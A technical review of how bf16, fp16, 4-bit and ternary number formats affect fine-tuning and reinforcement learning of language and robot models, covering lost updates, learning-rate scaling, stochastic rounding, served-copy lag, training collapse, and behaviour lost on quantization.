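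A trainable weight can still lose most of its updates. Singh compared the weights before and after every hundredth optimizer step while fine-tuning SmolVLA, a small robot model. With all trainable weights in bf16 and a learning rate of 0.0001, between 79% and 99% of the updates vanished at each check. Only 12% of the relevant weights were too large to respond to a step of 0.0001, but most of Adam's steps were much smaller than that. At a learning rate of 0.00001, at least 96% of the updates vanished. With an fp32 copy of the weights, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed unchanged in a step.

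Rounding can cancel weight decay completely. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction at each step, and in two of the codebases that Singh examined, LeRobot and openpi, the optimizer applies this shrinkage separately from the gradient update. The fraction is far below 1/512, so rounding restores the old value every time.

### What the lost updates cost

Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, tested the effect of rounding weights separately from the effect of rounding everything else. They trained BERT-Base, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 84.3% in 32-bit training and 77.5% when they stored and rounded every quantity in bf16. When they kept the weights in 32 bits and everything else in bf16, accuracy returned to 84.3%. An image classifier and an advertising model showed the same pattern.

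They also proved a result for plain gradient descent. Let *w*\* be the best possible set of weights, let *ε* be the relative rounding error of the format, and let *L* be a bound on how quickly the gradient changes. Rounding cancels the entire step once the distance from *w*\* is at most

*ε*/(*ηL* + *ε*) · min |*w*\*ⱼ|,

where the minimum is the size of the smallest weight in *w*\*. Lowering the learning rate makes this region larger. Normally a smaller step lets training settle closer to the optimum, but here it makes training stop farther away. The proof assumes a model that can fit every training example, so that gradients shrink to zero near *w*\*. Adam rescales its gradients, so the formula does not carry over to it exactly, but a lower learning rate widens the set of frozen weights under Adam too.

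Many fine-tuning runs lower the learning rate over time. If a run started at 0.00005 and ended at 0.000005, the share of weights that cannot change would rise from around 40% to around 90%, going by Shiromani's figures. Zamirai and colleagues likewise found that the gap in training accuracy was small at first and grew in the middle and late stages. A curve that flattens near the end of such a run may therefore reflect rounding as well as completed learning.

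In Singh's experiments on simulated object-moving tasks for robots, keeping an fp32 copy of the weights raised the success rate of the larger model, π0.5, from 89.0% to 97.7% at its default learning rate and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a tenth of that rate. SmolVLA's success rate rose from 59.3% to 69.5% at its default rate and from 4.3% to 49.3% at a tenth of it, although the default-rate gain shrank to 4.2 points when the robot replanned more often. These differences were hard to predict from the training loss, which in SmolVLA's default-rate runs ended at 0.29 without the copy and 0.26 with it. The largest gains came from short runs at low learning rates, where even the models with the fp32 copy had not finished learning.

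Singh used the same learning rate on both sides of each comparison. Since bf16 storage discards small updates, it acts partly like a lower learning rate, and a higher nominal rate might have recovered some of the loss.

### Why precision and learning rate cannot vary independently

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how rounding changes the best learning rate. A language model is a stack of similar layers called transformer blocks, and they trained only the last *k* blocks while varying *k*. To a first approximation, one optimizer step lowers the loss by

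*η* · *D* · *φ*(*η*).

*D* is the reduction per unit of learning rate that the trainable blocks would achieve without rounding, and *φ* is the fraction of that reduction that remains after rounding. Each block contributes a similar amount, so *D* grows in proportion to *k*.

With fp32 master weights, *φ* is 1. Chen and colleagues measured it for bf16 by saving the weights, gradients and update directions at several points in training and applying the same update at many learning rates. Over the relevant range, *φ* rose roughly in proportion to *η*, because a higher learning rate makes more updates large enough to change the stored weights. The loss reduction is then proportional to *kη* with master weights and to *kη*² without them. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the loss reduction per step with master weights, but cuts it to about a quarter without them.

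If the best learning rate keeps the loss reduction per step roughly constant, it should scale as 1/*k* with master weights and as 1/√*k* with direct bf16 updates. The best measured rates approximately followed these rules in SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In the reinforcement learning runs, the fitted exponents were −0.80 with master weights (predicted −1) and −0.57 with direct bf16 updates (predicted −0.5). The exact best rates are uncertain because most of the sweeps used one random seed and several neighboring rates gave nearly equal results.

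The practical differences are large. These are the best rates for two Llama models with about a billion weights and 16 blocks:

| Training | Blocks trained | fp32 master weights | Direct bf16 updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0.000061 | 0.00012 | 2 |
| SFT | 16 | 0.0000054 | 0.000031 | 6 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.000022 | 8 |
| DPO | 16 | 0.00000017 | 0.0000054 | 32 |

Suppose a researcher tests whether precision affects DPO on all 16 blocks by giving an fp32 run and a bf16 run the same learning rate. At 0.00000017, which suits the fp32 run, every bf16 weight larger than about 0.00009 would be frozen. At 0.0000054, which suits the bf16 run, the fp32 run would be at 32 times its best rate. Either way, the result would mostly reflect a poor choice of learning rate. Tuning each run separately avoids this problem, but the experiment then compares two combinations of learning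 rate and precision instead of isolating the effect of precision.

When Chen and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each precision, the precisions performed about equally. They fine-tuned all 32 blocks of a 6.7-billion-weight coding model, using a learning rate of 0.0000076 with master weights and 0.000061 without. Both versions solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. On a stricter version of the test, the model trained with master weights scored 57.9% and the one trained without them scored 57.3%. These are only final scores, and the two runs may have behaved differently during training because their learning rates differed eightfold.

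Which of the two precisions performs better can depend on the learning rate. Singh cites an experiment on a language model with 187 million weights. At a learning rate of 0.0002, fp32 master weights gave a higher loss on unseen text than bf16 storage, but they gave a lower loss at 0.0001 and 0.00005. Singh also cites two reinforcement learning reports, each based on a single seed, in which training collapsed after the developers added fp32 master weights and left the learning rate unchanged. Rounding had been reducing the effective step size, and restoring the lost updates made it too large.

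### Stochastic rounding and Kahan summation

Two older numerical techniques keep small updates without a full fp32 copy. Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two neighboring values, with probabilities that make the average correct. If *a* lies between the representable values *l* and *u*, it rounds up with probability

(*a* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

In the running example, an update of 0.000001 is about 1/122 of a bf16 step. With stochastic rounding, most updates leave the weight unchanged, but about one in 122 moves it by a full step of 0.000122. After 1,000 updates, the weight has moved from 0.02002 by 0.001 on average, as intended, with a typical random deviation of about 0.00035. Stochastic rounding needs no extra memory, but it adds noise to every weight.

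Kahan summation is deterministic. It keeps a second 16-bit number, *c*, that records the rounding error left over from earlier updates. For each new update *u*, the software

1. subtracts the old error to get a corrected update, *y* = *u* − *c*;
2. adds *y* to the weight and rounds the result to bf16;
3. sets *c* to the change that actually occurred minus *y*.

After the first update in the example, the weight has not moved and *c* is −0.000001. The next corrected update is 0.000002, and each one after that is larger by 0.000001. After about 61 updates, the total passes the half-step and the weight jumps by 0.000122. This is about 0.000061 too far, and *c* stores the excess so that later updates can correct for it. The error term *c* is also a bf16 number, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the weight, so its dead zone is much narrower. Storing it takes two extra bytes per weight, compared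 with four for an fp32 master copy kept beside the bf16 weights.

Zamirai and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary rounding to the nearest value, averaging three seeds on simulated 16-bit hardware:

| Model and measure | 32-bit | bf16, nearest | bf16, stochastic | bf16, Kahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence inference, accuracy | 84.26 | 77.53 | 84.35 | 84.45 |
| ResNet-50, image classification, accuracy | 75.70 | 67.10 | 75.45 | 75.61 |
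| BERT, Wikipedia text, perplexity (lower is better) | 5.50 | 56.88 | 5.84 | 5.45 |

Both methods recovered nearly all of the loss, and Kahan summation came slightly closer to 32-bit training where a gap remained.

Chen and colleagues used stochastic rounding to test their explanation of the learning-rate rule. They first kept the gradients and Adam's running averages in fp32 and rounded only the weights to bf16, and the best rate still scaled as 1/√*k*. When they then changed only the rounding method, from nearest to stochastic, the scaling returned to 1/*k* and the best rates fell to the fp32 level. This is strong evidence that the loss of small updates causes the difference, since the weights were in bf16 in both sets of runs.

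In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) applied stochastic rounding to a larger fine-tuning task. They trained all the weights of Google's Gemma 3 4B on competition mathematics, storing the weights in bf16 and using an optimizer that needs little memory. They report that this gave the performance benefits of full fine-tuning while using a similar amount of memory to LoRA. The result shows that stochastic rounding can work at this scale, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the rounding because the recipe also changed the optimizer and the batch size.

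### Why LoRA adapters should mostly escape

In bf16, an update is lost if it is smaller than about half the gap between neighboring values, and that gap is narrower for smaller weights. LoRA's trainable weights start out small. Every entry of *B* starts at exactly zero, where even a tiny update changes it. With a learning rate of 0.0002, the first Adam step takes an entry to about 0.0002, where half the gap is about 0.0000005. An update of 0.000001 can therefore still change the entry, though it would be lost on a weight of 0.02. The entries of *A* start at random values, so they lack this advantage, but LoRA usually uses higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. At 0.0002, a full-sized step can change any weight smaller than about 0.05.

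This protection weakens as the adapter's weights grow and as the learning rate falls. Adam's steps are also often much smaller than the learning rate, and those steps can still be lost to rounding. Keeping the adapter in fp32, the default in some libraries, avoids the problem.

Singh's estimates for robot models are consistent with this reasoning. In newly initialized bf16 LoRA adapters, at default learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.0005, almost every weight was small enough to change after a step the size of the learning rate. In one released adapter whose training ended at a tenfold lower rate, an estimated 28% of weights were too large to change. Singh did not measure how many smaller steps the adapters lost. That loss could be much higher than these estimates suggest, since the same kind of estimate for SmolVLA gave 12%, while the measured loss was at least 79%.

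Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence from rank-128 adapters that they trained on Llama-3.2-1B, once in fp32 and once in bf16. The best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√*k* in fp32 and at a similar or slightly slower pace in bf16. Precision changed the scaling much less than in full fine-tuning, as one would expect if most adapter updates survive, but they did not count lost updates.

Storing the adapter in fp32 removes the uncertainty and uses little extra memory. For a rank-64 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the weights take about one extra megabyte and Adam's running averages take about two more.

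## Do low-precision runs show sudden drops and jumps in ability?

Some low-precision runs do show sudden drops and jumps in ability, most clearly in reinforcement learning with a 16-bit served copy of the model. Researchers have recorded a few temporary spikes in perplexity during supervised fine-tuning on a 4-bit base, but no published experiment appears to show that 4-bit storage caused them.

### Supervised fine-tuning

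*QuAILoRA* (Lawton, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the few QLoRA curves with regular measurements. Its method, like CLoQ, starts the adapter at values that cancel part of the quantization error. The researchers fine-tuned models with 70 million to 30 billion weights on four instruction and dialogue datasets, usually for 1,000 steps, and measured perplexity on held-out text every 100 steps.

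In Lawton and colleagues' experiments, the perplexity of OPT-13B and OPT-30B spiked in the middle of fine-tuning, then recovered. With the standard adapter initialization, the two models ended at average perplexities of 3.77 and 3.66, compared with 3.33 for LLaMA-13B and 5.14 for Pythia-12B. The spikes could come from the 4-bit weights, the learning rate or something particular to OPT. The experiments can't separate these causes, because software errors limited OPT to a 4-bit base, while the other models were trained on both 4-bit and 8-bit bases, and no model was trained on a 16-bit base. But the LLaMA, BLOOM and Pythia runs used the same 4-bit format, and the paper mentions no spikes in them, so 4-bit storage is probably not enough to cause a spike on its own.

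Models trained with both 4-bit and 8-bit weights give firmer evidence about the effect of precision. On one dataset, six models had an average final perplexity of 7.02 with 4-bit weights and 6.87 with 8-bit weights. The improved initialization lowered the 4-bit models' perplexity at every stage of training and did not change how fast they learned. A fixed error introduced before training should have this effect, because it shifts the whole perplexity curve. However, measurements 100 steps apart can miss a short spike, and perplexity can stay level while a particular skill changes.

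An experiment with 8-bit arithmetic in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* did include a high-precision reference. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) wanted a server to help train a model without being able to read the training data. Their encryption method works only on integers, so they rounded the weights and the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B on math word problems for 2,500 steps, starting every run with the same weights, optimizer and data.

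In the simplest 8-bit version, each matrix had one scale, which the software set before training. The loss fell for about 700 steps and then jumped repeatedly. The final results depended more on how the software chose the scales than on the number of bits:

| Format | Scale for activations | Scale for weights | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | none | none | 1.24 |
| 8-bit | fixed, one per matrix | fixed, one per matrix | 33.4 |
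| 16-bit | fixed, one per matrix | fixed, one per matrix | 44.7 |
| 8-bit | recalculated, one per matrix | fixed, one per matrix | 1.49 |
| 16-bit | recalculated, one per matrix | fixed, one per matrix | 1.25 |
| 8-bit | recalculated, one per token | fixed, one per channel | 1.24 |

The loss in the 16-bit run with fixed scales also rose, but later, starting around step 2,000. The 8-bit run with the finest scales matched fp32. Frery and colleagues attribute the jump to the limited range of a single fixed scale, and suspect that the gradients exploded. Since the runs were otherwise matched, the experiment is good evidence that a poor rounding scheme can destabilize LoRA hundreds of steps into training. It doesn't show that QLoRA has the same problem, because QLoRA doesn't round activations to a fixed integer grid.

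No published study appears to have fine-tuned a text-generating model on both a 4-bit and a 16-bit base, in otherwise identical runs, and tested its abilities at frequent intervals. In one of the closest comparisons, *Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents*, Yasuno (2026) trained a 344-million-weight Japanese BERT classifier for 20 epochs to identify the causes of bridge damage. LoRA on an fp32 base and QLoRA on an NF4 base each classified 101 of 116 test cases correctly. On a more varied set of 100 cases, QLoRA scored 47% and LoRA 34%. Yasuno suggests that rounding limited overfitting, but a 13-point difference on 100 cases is weak evidence for that.

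Comparisons of generative models mostly report final scores. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) found that QLoRA and 16-bit fine-tuning ended within 1.5 points of each other on each of three accuracy measures for three small models. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports averages of 74.7 for QLoRA and 74.8 for 16-bit LoRA over repeated runs. In the same paper, QLoRA trailed another 4-bit method by 1.1 points with a single seed, but by only 0.3 points over three seeds, because QLoRA's first seed was its worst. A single pair of training curves could therefore differ by as much as a point at any checkpoint, even if precision had no effect.

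### A served copy that lags behind the optimizer

In reinforcement learning, the rounded served copy affects training as well as evaluation, because it writes the answers from which the model learns. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied the usual arrangement:

1. The served copy, in bf16, writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores them.
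2. The trainer computes gradients from those answers, also using weights rounded to bf16.
3. The optimizer adds the resulting update to the fp32 master weights.
4. The software rounds the master weights to the nearest bf16 values, which become the new served copy.

At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in reinforcement learning, most updates fall inside the dead zone in step 4. In the Qwen3-1.7B model, only 0.4–0.5% of the served weights changed at each step. Updates too small to change the served weights still accumulate in the master weights, but Gao and Gao estimate the served copy lags 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer.

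One experiment measured the effect of a single optimizer step on 64 knights-and-knaves problems, logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The version of the model that generated its answers in fp32 improved from 0.17 to 0.84 after one step, while the bf16 version was still at 0.19 after three. One small step is unlikely to have taught the model logic, so the jump suggests that it could already solve many of the puzzles and that the update changed how it answered. Whatever the cause, the update to the fp32 weights produced a large change in measured ability that tests of the bf16 copy could not detect.

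Longer runs showed the same delay. With Muon, an optimizer whose updates are nearly uniform in size, almost no single update was large enough to change a bf16 weight. With ordinary rounding, accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 0.12 at the start to 0.15 at step 9 and 0.22 at step 19. With a rounding method that preserves small updates on average, accuracy reached 0.51 and 0.79 at the same steps. Ordinary rounding can thus make a gradual change in the master weights look like a long plateau followed by a rise.

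Training software normally doesn't measure this lag, because it compares token probabilities from the trainer and the answer generator, which both use weights rounded to bf16. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, those two log-probabilities differed by only about 0.01 per token throughout training. The log-probability difference between the master weights and the served copy grew to 0.10–0.16 on MATH and about 0.45 on knights and knaves. A difference of 0.45 means that one copy gives a token about 1.6 times the probability the other does.

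### Fair Cast and the zebra-puzzle collapse

Gao and Gao propose a fix called Fair Cast. It either replaces ordinary rounding of the master weights with stochastic rounding or carries each rounding remainder over to the next export, much as Kahan summation does. It also makes the trainer compute its loss on the same rounded weights that generated the answers.

Both the new rounding method and training on the exact served copy are necessary. With the new rounding method alone, the trainer and the serving program used differently rounded models. All four long runs that carried over the remainders fell to zero accuracy. With stochastic rounding, a 0.6-billion-weight model dropped from 0.61 to 0.13 on GSM8K by step 19 and began to repeat the same text endlessly. Training on the served copy with ordinary rounding made little difference.

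Fair Cast helped most on zebra puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-1.7B on them for 150 steps with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. In all three runs with ordinary rounding, accuracy rose to about 0.57 and then fell, ending at 0.33 on average. This collapse was less common with Fair Cast. Three of the four Fair Cast runs ended between 0.62 and 0.70, close to the 0.69 of a run that generated its answers in fp32. The fourth stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 for 130 steps and then dropped to 0.34 in the last 15.

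The model may still have been able to solve the puzzles despite its lower score. Between steps 30 and 60, its answers grew longer, and the share that hit the token limit on test puzzles reached 47–89%. A model that runs out of space before stating its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is correct up to that point. Retesting the collapsed model with a higher limit would show how much of the drop came from length. Gao and Gao tried penalizing overlong answers during training, but accuracy still fell, to 0.45.

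On the game of Nim, Fair Cast mainly affected the timing of the gains. It led by 10 to 30 points through step 100 and peaked at 0.736, against 0.596 with ordinary rounding, but by step 150 it had fallen to 0.580, close to the 0.570 with ordinary rounding. Ordinary rounding cannot explain that drop of about 16 points. On MATH, Fair Cast was 5.5 points ahead at step 150 and 0.8 points behind at step 300, but both differences are within the noise of a 128-problem test.

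Across 25 matched pairs of runs, Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18, within one point in 6, and more than one point behind in 1. The average gain was 6.1 points, and gains were largest on tasks that need long answers. Because the runs in each pair used the same software, model and training problems, these experiments are better evidence about the effects of rounding than a comparison of separately tuned runs.

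### Master weights can score far below the served copy

Testing the saved master weights may show a different training history from testing the served copy. In a run with ordinary rounding, the served copy solved 59.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval+ at step 99 (about 98 of 164), while the master weights solved 9.1% (about 15). On another programming test, the master weights scored 20 to 30 points lower than the served copy.

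The master weights scored worse even though they were more precise. This is probably because the served copy hardly moves, so it keeps producing similar answers and similar gradients. The optimizer then keeps pushing the master weights in the same direction, even after they have gone too far. Rounding keeps this overshoot out of the served copy, so it never affects the answers or the rewards that could correct it.

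The master weights could also score 30 points below the served copy at one checkpoint and level with it 50 steps later. Gao and Gao attribute this to weights crossing the boundaries between bf16 values. Tests of the master weights alone would then show a sudden loss of ability and a recovery, even though the model that generated the training answers was stable. They tested both copies in nine runs with ordinary rounding. Five had a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint, and two had one that large at the end. In 12 Fair Cast runs, the copies never differed by more than three points.

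The same problem can appear when developers save a model in a new format. Gao and Gao converted master weights in four ways and measured accuracy in percent. Countdown is an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Saved format | HumanEval+, ordinary rounding | Countdown, ordinary rounding | HumanEval+, Fair Cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 64.6 |
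| fp16 | 16.5 | 10.2 | 62.2 |
| 8-bit, via bf16 | 60.4 | 20.3 | 61.0 |
| 8-bit, via fp16 | 28.1 | 10.2 | 61.0 |

After training with ordinary rounding, the finer fp16 format did worse than bf16 because it kept small changes that bf16 had removed. The HumanEval+ model's answers also averaged 1,679 tokens in fp16, compared with 344 in bf16. Resuming training from the fp32 checkpoint carries the same risk because that checkpoint also contains the untested changes.

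### A task on which rounding helped

Ordinary rounding did better than Fair Cast on a set of problems about functions on lists. By step 29 under Fair Cast, the model had stopped showing its reasoning and gave only answers, with a median length of 13 characters. Its accuracy leveled off at 0.523. With ordinary rounding, it kept writing derivations of about 600 tokens and reached 0.668. Gao and Gao conclude that the lag under ordinary rounding kept the model from committing too quickly to a shortcut that earned rewards early in training.

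They tested this idea by adding a deliberate delay. Instead of rounding the latest master weights *θ*, they rounded a running average,

*m*ₜ = (1 − *α*)*m*ₜ₋₁ + *αθ*ₜ,

which lags by about 1/*α* steps. A lag of about 20 steps raised accuracy to 0.707 and 0.709 in two runs, above ordinary rounding, and the model kept its full derivations. A lag of about 100 steps gave 0.666, nearly the same as ordinary rounding. The benefit evidently came from the delay, which a developer can add without relying on bf16 to produce it.

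The largest model in the main comparison had 4 billion weights, and all the experiments used the same training code. Many configurations used only one seed. Gao and Gao put the standard error of a difference between two runs at about three points with 512 test problems and six points with 128, so many of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMoE-1B-7B, the rounding methods gave similar MATH scores. The findings apply to training all of a model's weights, but Gao and Gao expect LoRA adapters to avoid most of the lag if the software serves them separately from the base model.

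### Does bf16 make reinforcement learning collapse?

Qi and colleagues also blame bf16 for collapses in reinforcement learning, but they attribute the collapses to a different mechanism, a mismatch between the program that generates answers and the program that computes gradients. Because of this mismatch, training uses answers from a slightly different model than the one being updated.

One study compared bf16 and fp16 in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat, using 1,460 mathematics problems that a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights already solved in 20–80% of its attempts. A sound training method should therefore bring the model's training accuracy close to 100%. In bf16, GRPO peaked at 73% in VeRL and 84% in Oat and then collapsed. Correcting each token for the difference between the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model raised the peaks to 82% and 88%,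 but training still collapsed. Correcting whole answers prevented the collapse, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped at 95%. In fp16, even a basic training method reached 99% without collapsing.

Qi and colleagues then varied the precision of each program separately. Training in bf16 became fully stable when they generated the answers in fp32, though generation took nearly three times as long. Precision therefore affected stability in their setup, but the test may not isolate the mismatch between programs, because generating answers in fp32 could also remove the lag that Gao and Gao describe. Fp16 reduces that lag too, because its steps are one-eighth the size of bf16's.

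A LoRA run also collapsed when Qi and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The bf16 run failed after about 600 steps, while the fp16 run remained stable. Rounding mostly doesn't erase updates to LoRA adapters, so lost updates are a less likely cause here, unless the software merged the adapter into the bf16 base model before generating answers.

*Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, also reports that fp16 brings the two programs closer together. Switching Qwen3-4B from bf16 to fp16 reduced the average difference in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The fp16 run reached a positive reward after about 15 steps and the bf16 run after about 30, but their final rewards differed by less than 0.03. A test around step 20 would have shown a precision effect that later almost disappeared. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026)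 reports that the variety of a model's answers increased instead of collapsing when training used fp16 and a separate correction to how the software rounded log-probabilities. The experiment combined the two changes, so it does not show how much fp16 contributed.

The main evidence against Qi and colleagues comes from *Beyond Precision*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy collapsed around step 300, and training collapsed in much the same way when they switched to fp16.

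They argue that training makes the mismatch grow. In their runs, it rose with the size of the gradients, which should have shrunk as the model fitted its data. Reducing the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small, which would be surprising if the number format were the mismatch's only cause. Progress at the lower rate was slow and uneven, with a sudden surge around step 1,500. A bf16 served copy catching up with its master weights could produce such a surge, but the experiment does not test this.

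Cutting the learning rate from the start wastes the early period in which training is stable, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a warning sign. They found one in the length of the answers, which roughly tripled within a short period, around step 110 for the 4B model and step 90 for an 8B model. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the error in the gradient is at most

*C* · *T*²,

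where *T* is the length of the answer and *C* depends on the mismatch per token. Tripling the length makes this upper limit nine times as large, although the actual error may grow less.

Their schedule keeps the learning rate constant until about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, then halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. On the 4B model, a halving interval of 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 steps only delayed it. The same schedule stabilized the fp16 run. This success does not rule out rounding as a contributing cause, because a lower learning rate reduces the harm from many sources of error. The schedule may lengthen the lag in the served copy, since smaller updates are more likely to fall in the dead zone.

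Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, used the same model and 1,460 problems as Qi and colleagues. They kept fp32 master weights and generated answers with the inference program vLLM. In their setup, bf16 training collapsed only when vLLM used a set of compiler optimizations called TorchInductor. Turning these off prevented the collapse and slowed each training step by less than 2%. They saw the same pattern on a second model and in every vLLM version they tested, from 0.12 to 0.17.

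They then removed the mismatch by modifying the two programs to produce identical probabilities, down to the last bit, for the same weights and text. The bf16 run no longer collapsed, but it still learned more slowly than the fp16 run. After the first four optimizer steps, 1.2% of the bf16 weights had changed, compared with 9.2% of the fp16 weights. Nazemi and colleagues also simulated bf16 with one, two and three extra fraction bits. Each additional bit sped up learning, and the version with three extra bits closely matched fp16.

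Stochastic rounding of the master weights also closed the gap on models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion weights. Doubling the bf16 learning rate did too, but at high rewards the model had drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting behavior as in fp16. With ordinary bf16 rounding, scores on competition problems were lower at first but usually caught up later. Nazemi and colleagues also found that stochastic rounding has to apply to both the trainer and the program that generates answers, which agrees with the Fair Cast experiments. Switching to fp16 is not always practical, because in early tests on a much larger model it often failed when values exceeded its range.

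Bf16 is neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse, since Zhang and colleagues observed a collapse in fp16, and Nazemi and colleagues trained in bf16 without one. Differences between the two programs can destabilize training, and coarse rounding can enlarge them. The evidence that bf16 delays learning is stronger, because it comes from two teams and the delay persists after those differences are gone. The zebra-puzzle collapse is harder to classify. Fair Cast usually prevented it, which suggests that the lag contributed, but Gao and Gao also used vLLM, so its compiler optimizations may have contributed too.

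Higher precision can even make a collapse worse. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared bf16 storage with fp32 master weights in a model that controls robots. At the same learning rate, one method's average score over ten evaluations was 0.60 in bf16 and 0.39 with master weights. Over the last three evaluations, the averages were 0.59 and 0.24. Discarding small updates had limited the collapse in bf16, as in the two reinforcement learning collapses that Singh cites.

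### Training with 4-bit arithmetic

Some developers also use 4-bit floating-point numbers, or FP4, for the matrix calculations in training. This is much harder to do than QLoRA, which calculates in 16 bits. Most research on FP4 training concerns pretraining, the long initial training on general text.

Simple FP4 training can fail abruptly. Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*. Without separate scales for small blocks of numbers, FP4 training became unstable after about 20 billion tokens. Every version with block scales remained stable.

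The choice of blocks matters because training uses many matrices twice, once as they are and once transposed. If the blocks are short rows, transposing regroups the numbers and gives them different scales, so the gradients are computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. Rahimifar and colleagues used square blocks for weights and gradients, so the same numbers stay together and keep the same scale when the matrix is transposed. Their final loss was about 1.1% higher than with bf16, compared with about 2% for other block methods. The gap was about 1% for models with 7 and 30 billion weights. They simulated FP4 in software, so these results cover accuracy but not speed.

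Individual activations in a model can spike even when its abilities do not. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked unusually large activations while training models in NVFP4. Early in training, the spikes were brief and moved between channels, but later they settled in a small, fixed set. Because such outliers make rounding less accurate for their whole blocks, the researchers added a correction for the affected channels and kept some sensitive operations in higher precision. In a 1.3-billion-weight model, these changes reduced the loss gap to bf16 from 0.94% to 0.58%.

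## Does a fine-tuned behavior survive conversion to lower precision?

Converting a finished model to 8 or 4 bits usually preserves its general abilities well. A behavior that fine-tuning added through very small weight changes is more easily lost. In several documented cases, the converted model acted much as it had before fine-tuning.

### How rounding can erase a learned change

If fine-tuning moves the example weight from 0.02 to 0.021, its NF4 value stays at 0.0197 and the learned change disappears.

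The same change can have a larger effect on a weight near a boundary. A weight that moves from 0.023 to 0.024 passes the boundary at 0.0234, so its NF4 value jumps from 0.0197 to 0.0270. If the original weights lie evenly between the boundaries, the share that cross one is about

*δ*/*Δ*,

where *δ* is the learned change and *Δ* is the spacing between levels. Here about one weight in seven crosses, and each of those moves about seven times too far. The average change survives, but a few large jumps now carry it.

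Rounding removes more of the fine-tuned change if the original weights were already on the grid. A weight that starts at exactly 0.0197 has to move by at least 0.0034 before its NF4 value changes, so a change of 0.001 is always lost. QLoRA's base weights start on the grid, so merging an adapter and rounding to NF4 again can delete much of what the adapter learned.

Rounding also adds noise, which pushes weights in directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. This tends to weaken many abilities at once, not particularly to restore the old model. If rounding has instead erased the learned changes, the old behavior should return while other abilities stay largely intact. Behavior alone isn't always enough to distinguish erasure from noise, because noise might break a fragile new behavior and leave the old one in its place. Comparing the converted model's weights with those of a converted copy of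 the original gives better evidence.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, trained DeepSeek-V3 to converse in a distinctive style and then converted it from bf16 to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's style score fell from 1.71 to 1.08, toward the base model's 0.22, while its general ability score went from 1.44 to 1.49. These scores are consistent with the conversion erasing changes made in training, but the weights are harder to interpret. About 55% of them still differed from the base in the direction that training had moved them. The rest either returned to their base values or differed from them in the opposite direction, and the measurement doesn't distinguish these outcomes.

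Yu and colleagues then searched for scales that minimized the rounding error, which lowered the style score further, to as little as 0.26. When they instead chose scales that preserved the direction of the learned changes, the score recovered to 1.72. A conversion with a small average error can still remove a fine-tuned behavior because most of each weight comes from the base model, and the error measure treats the part that fine-tuning added the same as the rest.

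### Ternary models that lost their fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from ternary models, which store each weight as −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. During fine-tuning, the software keeps a more precise latent value *w* for each weight, much like a master weight, and computes the ternary code as

*q* = round(clamp(*w*/*a*, −1, 1)).

Here *a* is the average magnitude of the latent values, and clamp limits the ratio to the range from −1 to 1. The code is nonzero when |*w*| is greater than *a*/2.

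Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, studied how three laboratories' documented tools export fine-tuned ternary models. Each export first converts the latent values to bf16. Fine-tuning starts from released latent values that are already in bf16, so the conversion can return a value exactly to its starting point. Suppose a latent value starts 0.3 bf16 steps below the threshold and training raises it by 0.4 steps, which changes its ternary code from 0 to 1. The export then rounds the latent value back to its starting point, and the code returns to 0. The bf16 conversion causes this reversal, not ternary rounding, which the model already used throughout training.

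Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GSM8K for 300 steps and tested it on 512 held-out problems. A strict grader accepted only a number written after the answer marker used in the training examples. A lenient grader took the last number in the response. On Falcon-E-1B-Base, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute, the export lowered strict accuracy from 58.79% to 0.78%, but the lenient score fell only to 47.07%.

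| Model | Learning rate | Strict accuracy before and after export | Change in lenient accuracy (points) | Code changes undone by bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B | 0.000003125 | 58.8% → 0.8% | −11.7 | 96.3% |
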